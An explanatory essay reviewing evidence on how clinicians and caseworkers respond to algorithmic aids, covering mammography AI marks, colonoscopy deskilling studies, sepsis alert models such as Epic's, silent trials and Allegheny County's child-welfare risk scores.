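When the radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues reread 758 mammograms with the program's scores and marks, they caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81% unaided, and cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. The program alone caught 69% and cleared 96%, so the radiologists' balance between missed cancers and false alarms had moved towards the program's. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught unaided and caught 16 that they had missed, while clearing 71 more healthy women. Only three radiologists took part, and the reduction in false alarms would be smaller in ordinary screening, where radiologists already clear nearly all healthy women.

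Whether marks help overall depends on how many cancers the program misses. Suppose readers always lose 32 percentage points on unmarked cancers, as they did in Chen's study. If the program marks 90% of cancers, readers need to gain only about 4 points on the marked ones to break even. If it marks 65%, as in that study's deliberately difficult set, they need to gain about 17.

### The Swedish screening trial

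MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Software that determines how many people examine an image is not a purely passive monitor, because it changes the screening process.

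*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that with AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it (ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and had 44% fewer readings to do. In the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

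The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI in exchange for its other benefits, so the trial met its target. But the apparent reduction could easily be due to chance.

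By a rough calculation from these rates, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Earlier treatment may save some of the women with these cancers, while others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

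MASAI is much better evidence about the overall benefit than the laboratory studies, because it used a real program, with its real error rate, on ordinary patients. It does not contradict those studies, since some radiologists in the trial may have dismissed cancers because the software had not marked them, but any such losses were smaller than the gains. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so we cannot tell how much the marks alone affected the radiologists.

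### Colonoscopy with the software off

The standard measure of a colonoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the rate was 44.7% with software and 36.7% without it.

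Results from routine practice are mixed. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, the software raised detection among both weaker and stronger doctors (Calafiore, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, 2026). But a randomised trial in German private practices found similar detection rates with and without AI (ReachMD, *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial*, 2026). Zhou's hospital dropped the software after a three-month trial in which the rates were 40.1% with it and 41.8% without.

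Even where the software raises detection, the extra adenomas it finds are often tiny. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial in centres with high detection rates, found more adenomas per examination with the software, but mainly very small ones. According to UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline in favour of the software, then changed it to no recommendation after heavy public comment. Nobody yet knows whether the software prevents cancers or deaths.

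Doctors also worry about deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after working with a machine's help. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of physicians said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which installed polyp-detection software for a trial in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those on AI-off days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more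 than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the AI was installed, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 10.5. According to The Hospitalist, the rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

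If the software caused this fall, the effect of the display is also harder to judge. The ASCO Post gives the detection rate on examinations with AI as 25.3% (186 of 734). That is about 3 points higher than on AI-off days in the same period, which makes the software seem helpful, but about 3 points lower than in the months before installation. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but they illustrate how a monitor can look helpful because people have become worse at working without it. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests that this may have exaggerated the benefit in earlier randomised trials, if doctors in those trials alternated between working with and without AI.

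### Did the doctors really get worse?

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the centres that winter. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

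The low rate with AI on also fits this explanation, because detection would fall with or without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the original trial randomly assigned all the later patients to have no AI, and that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The loss may have been limited to small growths, which are easier to overlook, but the study was too small to detect a modest change in cancers.

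Even if the software did cause the doctors to find less, three months seems a short time for people with decades of practice to lose an ability. They may instead have changed how they looked. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the picture when the software was on, and they suspect that doctors start looking for marks instead of polyps. In another letter on the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version, in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the lining. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

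A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss in polyp detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after were about the same.

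Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. Their trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, which may have accounted for most of any loss in Poland. And the software had not measurably helped the experienced Norwegians even while they used it. Some doctors find its sound disturbing and its false marks tiring, and people who pay little attention to a monitor have little reason to depend on it. There is even less evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors.

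*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without it did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. This is reassuring, although three more years of practice could have improved doctors' skills in other ways and hidden a loss.

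A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that marks on trivial growths distract doctors. But cancers are usually much easier to see than small polyps, so it is hard to believe that a few boxes on the screen made experienced doctors overlook half of them. The centre did not assign patients to rooms at random, so a difference between the patients that the researchers' matching failed to remove seems at least as likely an explanation.

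### Recording one's own reading first

Radiologists can guard against some of these errors by recording their own reading before they see the marks. They then have to search the whole image without knowing what the software will mark, which should help most with the cancers it misses. A hospital that kept these records could also measure how the marks change its radiologists' readings, and see whether their unaided readings are getting worse.

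The evidence that this improves decisions is mostly indirect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had 10 trainee radiologists rate 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the trainees saw their own ratings alongside the AI's output and could change them. They changed 9.7%, close to the one in ten in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Before seeing the AI's output, the trainees identified 72.0% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious enough for further action, and afterward they identified 82.3%.

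No group of trainees reread the images without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. The experts' opinion was the only standard, without biopsies to confirm it. Still, the trainees used the AI's output even after committing to their own answers, and on balance their changes brought them closer to the experts.

A radiologist can still abandon a reading after recording it. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, nearly all the changes between the two readings were from suspicious to normal. The two radiologists who shared one reading position reclassified 66 suspicious images as normal, 25 of which were cancers. In the other position, 102 were reclassified as normal, 32 of which were cancers.

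A stricter rule would let radiologists add findings after seeing the marks but not withdraw any. It would have kept those 25 and 32 cancers under suspicion, but also 41 and 70 healthy women whom the radiologists had rightly cleared. That might be worthwhile in a set where half the women have cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred does, the same rule could cause many more false alarms for each cancer it kept radiologists from dismissing.

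Recording a reading before seeing the marks also takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, double reading took radiologists an average of 21 seconds an image without AI and 13 seconds with it. Most of that saving disappears if radiologists must do a full reading of their own and then review the marks. Busy radiologists might also rush the first reading because they know the marks are coming. A hospital could detect this by checking the recorded readings against later diagnoses.

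In colonoscopy the remedy is impractical, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have regular sessions with the software off, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend the same for practising doctors, along with separate checks on performance with and without AI. But after the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If the software caused the fall, this practice was not enough to prevent it, and hospitals may also need to train doctors in how to search when the software is off.

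## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients who get antibiotics and intravenous fluids early are more likely to survive, but the early signs, such as fast breathing or confusion, have many other causes.

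Sepsis alerts are much easier to ignore than the marks that software puts on mammograms. Sepsis software rescores every patient several times an hour, and its alerts interrupt nurses and doctors who may be busy with somebody else, whereas a radiologist is already examining the mammogram when the marks appear.

### From a score to an antibiotic

Some alerts simply count warning signs. In SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, software checked the breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state that staff had recorded for each patient. According to Critical Care Reviews, the software raised an alert when at least two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours.

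The Epic Sepsis Model predicts sepsis from items in a patient's record. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The developers used past records from three health care organisations to work out how much weight to give each item, including whether the patient was getting antibiotics. The software used these weights to score new patients from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hospitals chose the score that would trigger an alert. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

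In SCREEN, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician. According to NEJM Clinician, the hospitals expected them to acknowledge the alert, document it and consider acting on it. The recommended response began with a bedside examination. Staff could then culture the blood for bacteria and test it for lactate, which builds up when organs are short of oxygen. They could also start fluids and antibiotics.

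The alert can fail to help the patient at any of these steps. A nurse may not see it, or may click to acknowledge it without visiting the patient. A nurse who does visit may decide the patient looks well. The doctor may wait for test results before ordering antibiotics, and the drug may then take hours to reach the patient.

### Outside tests of the Epic model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time (an AUROC of 0.63), compared with 50% for random guessing. This was much worse than Epic had reported.

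At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and most of those had received timely antibiotics anyway, while 183 had not. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise way to identify sepsis.

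Epic released a second version in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. The new version uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Epic designed it to answer criticisms of the first version, including that it used antibiotics as an input.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying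 on scores that early. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

Those figures count each visit once, but the model can raise many alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found an AUROC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual predictions. It also found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

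### How often staff ignore the alerts

Staff respond to some sepsis alerts far more often than others. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from 2026, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. In SCREEN, on wards where staff could see the alerts, nurses acknowledged them for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. TREWS, which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with help from nurses and intensive-care doctors, had the highest rate. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, staff at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, and for 53% within an hour.

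These rates do not all measure the same thing. Acknowledging an alert may take one click, but in a TREWS evaluation the clinician records a judgement about the patient. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

Overriding most sepsis alerts may well be good practice. If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, as in the 2021 test, a perfect doctor would override the alerts for the other 88%. Overriding alerts becomes dangerous when staff stop checking the patient first.

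An alert is also a poor way to get staff to read anything else. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a randomised trial in which researchers attached a short lesson for nurses to a sepsis alert. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff viewed the lesson only 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

There is little good evidence on whether staff override a larger share of alerts as the number grows. The better response to TREWS than to the Epic model fits the idea that they do. TREWS raised about 7 alerts per 100 patient visits, while the first Epic model flagged 18% of stays in the Michigan test. But more of the TREWS alerts were correct, and clinicians had helped to design the system, so the number of alerts may not explain the difference. In the survey of nurses, those with more alerts reported more overriding, but nurses on busy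 wards may have both more alerts and less time for each. A convincing test would vary the number of alerts at random while keeping their accuracy the same.

Hospitals can reduce the burden in the meantime. Wong and colleagues calculated that blocking repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. Hospitals can also have somebody check the alerts before they reach the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a programme for patients at risk of deteriorating, in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of flagged patients and passed their findings to the hospital's emergency team. This spares the bedside staff, but the remote nurses may develop alert fatigue themselves.

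### Do the alerts save lives?

According to the commentary on the Epic model, a trial of TREWS showed fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter periods of organ failure and faster antibiotics. But the study, published in 2022, was not randomised. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

Staff could see the alert in both groups, so this comparison measures how patients fared when clinicians responded quickly, not the effect of displaying the alert. Clinicians may respond fastest on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise, and these patients might do better even without an alert. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences in how ill the patients were, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

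Sepsis alerts save lives if they make treatment quicker and quicker treatment saves lives. Testing whether they make treatment quicker requires a comparison with patients whose clinicians saw no alert. A randomised trial at a hospital in Thailand made that comparison. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the standard-care group.

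In SCREEN, the software ran on all the wards but at first hid its alerts from staff. The researchers then made the alerts visible on one group of wards after another, in random order. The table shows what happened to patients who triggered an alert.

| Response | Visible alert | Hidden alert | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
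| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% | 7.6 |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% | 10.4 |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% | 8.6 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the display's effect. Most of these patients would have had antibiotics anyway, but about 9 in 100 seem to have received them because the alert was visible.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Staff received training along with the visible alerts, which may explain part of the effect. About 15% of patients triggered an alert on the wards with visible alerts and 18% on the others, so the two groups may have differed. Staff acknowledged alerts for about 12% of the patients in the hidden group, probably because some had moved to wards where the alerts were visible. This would make the effect look smaller than it was.

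The results on deaths are harder to interpret. Among about 60,000 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing how small the unadjusted difference was.

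Adjusting the results made sense because the periods with visible alerts came later, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the periods with hidden alerts. But the estimated benefit then depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic. The adjusted results also showed more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis and more bowel infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on. Accepting the adjusted reduction in deaths is therefore a reason to take these apparent harms seriously too.

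The trials in Thailand and Saudi Arabia therefore give fairly good evidence that sepsis alerts change treatment, and weaker evidence that they save lives. It may also matter who receives the alert. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, a registered trial with 25,668 emergency patients, compared no alert with alerts to the nurse, to the prescribing clinician, or to both. It excluded patients for whom staff had already ordered or completed the relevant steps of sepsis treatment. An alert could hardly help these patients.

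### When the model repeats the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the hospital's software adds these orders to the patient's record. A model that uses the record may then raise the patient's score and send the doctor an alert. The doctor's suspicion partly caused this alert, which appears to confirm the suspicion.

Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to investigate how far this explained the first Epic model's apparent accuracy. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy with all its scores, then with only the earlier ones.

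| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only the scores recorded after a blood culture was ordered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) presents this as the model giving higher risk scores to 53% of the patients who got sepsis. This misreads the AUROC, which measures how often the model scores a patient who got sepsis above one who didn't, not the share of cases it catches.

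Besides reliance on doctors' orders, a lack of information in patients' early records could also explain the fall. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's final drop may have come from more limited information or harder cases.

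An alert that arrives after the doctor has acted cannot make the doctor act sooner. Other models may have the same problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis that many models learn to predict. A model could predict that point several hours ahead and still alert after a good doctor would have started antibiotics.

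An alert that repeats the doctor's suspicion could also do harm. A doctor who takes it for an independent second opinion counts the same evidence twice. If nobody has suspected sepsis, the missing orders may keep the score low, which could reassure staff about a patient they have overlooked. Kamran and colleagues studied only the scores, so they did not test whether doctors make these mistakes.

The second Epic model seems to depend less on doctors' orders. In the test by Wong and colleagues, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they excluded scores produced after doctors first acted. In the cases it caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors acted. But staff could see its alerts, and some doctors may have acted because of them. The test would then count a suspicion caused by the model as one it had predicted.

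### Predictions that help bring about the outcome

Doctors sometimes give less treatment to patients with a poor outlook, because the treatment is scarce or they expect it to be futile. A prediction of death can then help to cause it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with incurable cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

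Suppose the model gives 100 patients a poor outlook, and 30 of them would survive for six months if treated. If the hospital withholds treatment, 10 survive. Predicting that all 100 will die within six months would be right for 70 patients with treatment and 90 without it, so the 20 additional deaths make the model look more accurate.

The error is also hard to see in the hospital's overall figures. Suppose the model gives another 100 patients a good outlook, and 60 of them survive under either policy. Its forecasts are then correct for 130 of the 200 patients (65%) before the change and 150 (75%) after it. A hospital that reviewed only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

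A different check would detect that something had changed. If the model had learned from old records that 30% of the first group survive, its predictions would no longer match the 10% who survive now. But hospitals often respond to such a mismatch by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would predict 10% survival, which would make withholding treatment seem even more reasonable.

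Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities match the results both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has not improved treatment decisions. Either the hospital still treats each group of patients as before, or it has changed treatment only where the treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. The researchers also use simulations to support their argument, but they do not measure harm in real patients. They note that doctors use prognostic scores in one type of lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, so the conditions for such harm exist.

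A high sepsis score usually leads to more treatment, which can make a useful model look bad. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would die without prompt treatment, and treatment saves 10 of them, a forecast of death is correct for 20 patients instead of 30. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this might help explain poor results like those of the 2021 Epic test. That seems unlikely for the Epic test because, as Kamran and colleagues note, it left out the stays in which the model could have sent alerts.

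The definition of sepsis can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ damage and doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the hospital's records will show a correct prediction instead of a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the second model's accuracy, although the proportion of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced it. The same effect may also have biased the comparison between the two versions, because the first was running silently by then and could no longer influence what doctors ordered.

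### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs but clinical staff do not see its scores, so it cannot influence the outcomes used to judge it. This is the only arrangement in which the monitor is purely passive. The model may still use signs of the doctors' suspicions in the record, but its scores cannot reinforce those suspicions. Researchers can then compare when the model produced each score with when doctors first acted on their own.

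In a silent trial, the model runs but staff don't see its alerts. A hospital can use one to learn how many alerts the model would raise, how many would be correct and how early they would come. It can also learn how often staff treat the flagged patients without an alert, a baseline that is usually missing and is needed to measure the effect of showing alerts. If doctors had already treated nearly all the real cases before the model flagged them, the hospital could decide not to switch the alerts on.

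A silent trial cannot show how staff would respond to alerts. They might ignore correct alerts, give needless antibiotics, or come to rely on the software and check patients less often. The accuracy measured in the trial may not last either, because alerts can change both the treatment and the records used to define sepsis.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether the alerts help patients by randomly choosing which caregivers can see a model's predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes. SCREEN similarly randomized wards, and the earlier Denver trial of fetal monitors randomized individual women in labour.

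A silent trial is easiest to run before staff start using the alerts. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have run both Epic models silently at the same time, but that the hospitals could not do this because they depended on the models for patient care.

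## Risk scores shown to child-welfare screeners and judges

Showing people wrong output is a more direct test than a silent trial of whether they simply follow a machine, but doing so deliberately would be unethical where children's safety is at stake. In 2016 and 2017, a software fault gave staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores for some families. The county let researchers study what the staff did.

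### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When somebody reports a child to the hotline, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. State law requires an investigation of certain reports, including those of physical or sexual abuse, so staff have discretion mainly over reports of neglect, which are far more common. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how staff used to choose. They considered what the caller had told them and could look up the family's records of arrests, foster care and contact with other county services, but had little guidance on how to weigh those records.

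In August 2016 the county introduced software that condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first version predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not. The screen displayed the highest score for any child in the report.

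A caseworker assessed the danger and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then saw the report and the score together and made the final decision. The investigators who visited families did not see the score.

If a child's foster-care score was 18 or higher, the screen showed a "mandatory" label. Supervisors could still decide against an investigation, but they had to document their reasons. The label therefore recommended an investigation and made it slightly harder to skip one.

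### What staff did with the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have produced. The fault made some database queries return zeros, so parts of a family's history could go uncounted. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The main data covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

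The tool changed which families staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, probably because they lacked the capacity for more. But among reports that qualified for the mandatory label under a correct calculation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the display blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The findings of these investigations support their choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

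Staff were worse at recognising scores that were too high, but only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Since 57% is still well above the 45% average, the mistaken labels may have led to some needless visits, although those families may also have had other problems that worried the staff.

The display alone does not easily explain why staff investigated reports that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The overall rate for these reports was 71%, so staff must have been investigating more of them than before the launch even when the screen gave no warning. The tool's arrival may have led them to examine the records more closely, or the fault may have mostly affected families whose danger was obvious from the call.

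The study was retrospective and the errors were not randomly assigned, so the reports with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The "correct" score was also a prediction, and a worker who disagreed with it could have been right. The results also don't show that staff noticed the errors, because a worker who gave the score little weight and listened carefully to the caller would have made similar decisions. Both noticing errors and giving the score little weight would have protected children from scores that were too low.

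### How workers compensated for the tool

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every report with a score of 15 or higher. They focused on the gap between the proportions of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. The county later gave them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in an *Extended Analysis* of the study.

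| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been, but barely different from their own earlier decisions. The table is therefore better evidence that workers resisted the tool than that the tool made them fairer.

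Some of this resistance was unavoidable. By a rough calculation from the corrected figures, following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, whereas the county investigated about 47%. At the county's rate, even a worker who trusted every score would have had to turn down many high-scoring cases. But a stricter cutoff would not remove the difference in racial gaps, because in the original analysis the tool alone produced a larger gap than the workers did at every cutoff from 10 upwards.

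A smaller gap is not necessarily a better result, since children in one group may be in more danger than those in the other. The corrections also reversed the study's comparison of accuracy. The tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less often in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data are enough to tell which was more accurate.

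The researchers visited the hotline in July 2021 to learn how workers reached their decisions. They watched staff at work and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The staff considered everything they knew about a report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. In a summary for GroupLens (2022), a research lab, the researchers describe a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the child's present situation. The tool, by contrast, used criminal history as a general predictor of risk.

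Supervisors also overruled many of the mandatory labels. Cheng and colleagues report that they did so for 21% of the children with a label, while the 66% investigation rate that De-Arteaga and colleagues report implies about a third. The two studies used different periods and data, and Cheng and colleagues' figure predates the corrections.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2010 to 2019, and found a larger effect on the racial gap. The gap fell by about 3 points, from 11, mostly among high-risk reports, for which the tool recommended an investigation by default. This suggests that the default had more effect than the score alone. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and their estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

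### Judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin

Judges who set bail also have to predict what a defendant will do. They must decide whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. In many American courts, they see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime.

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

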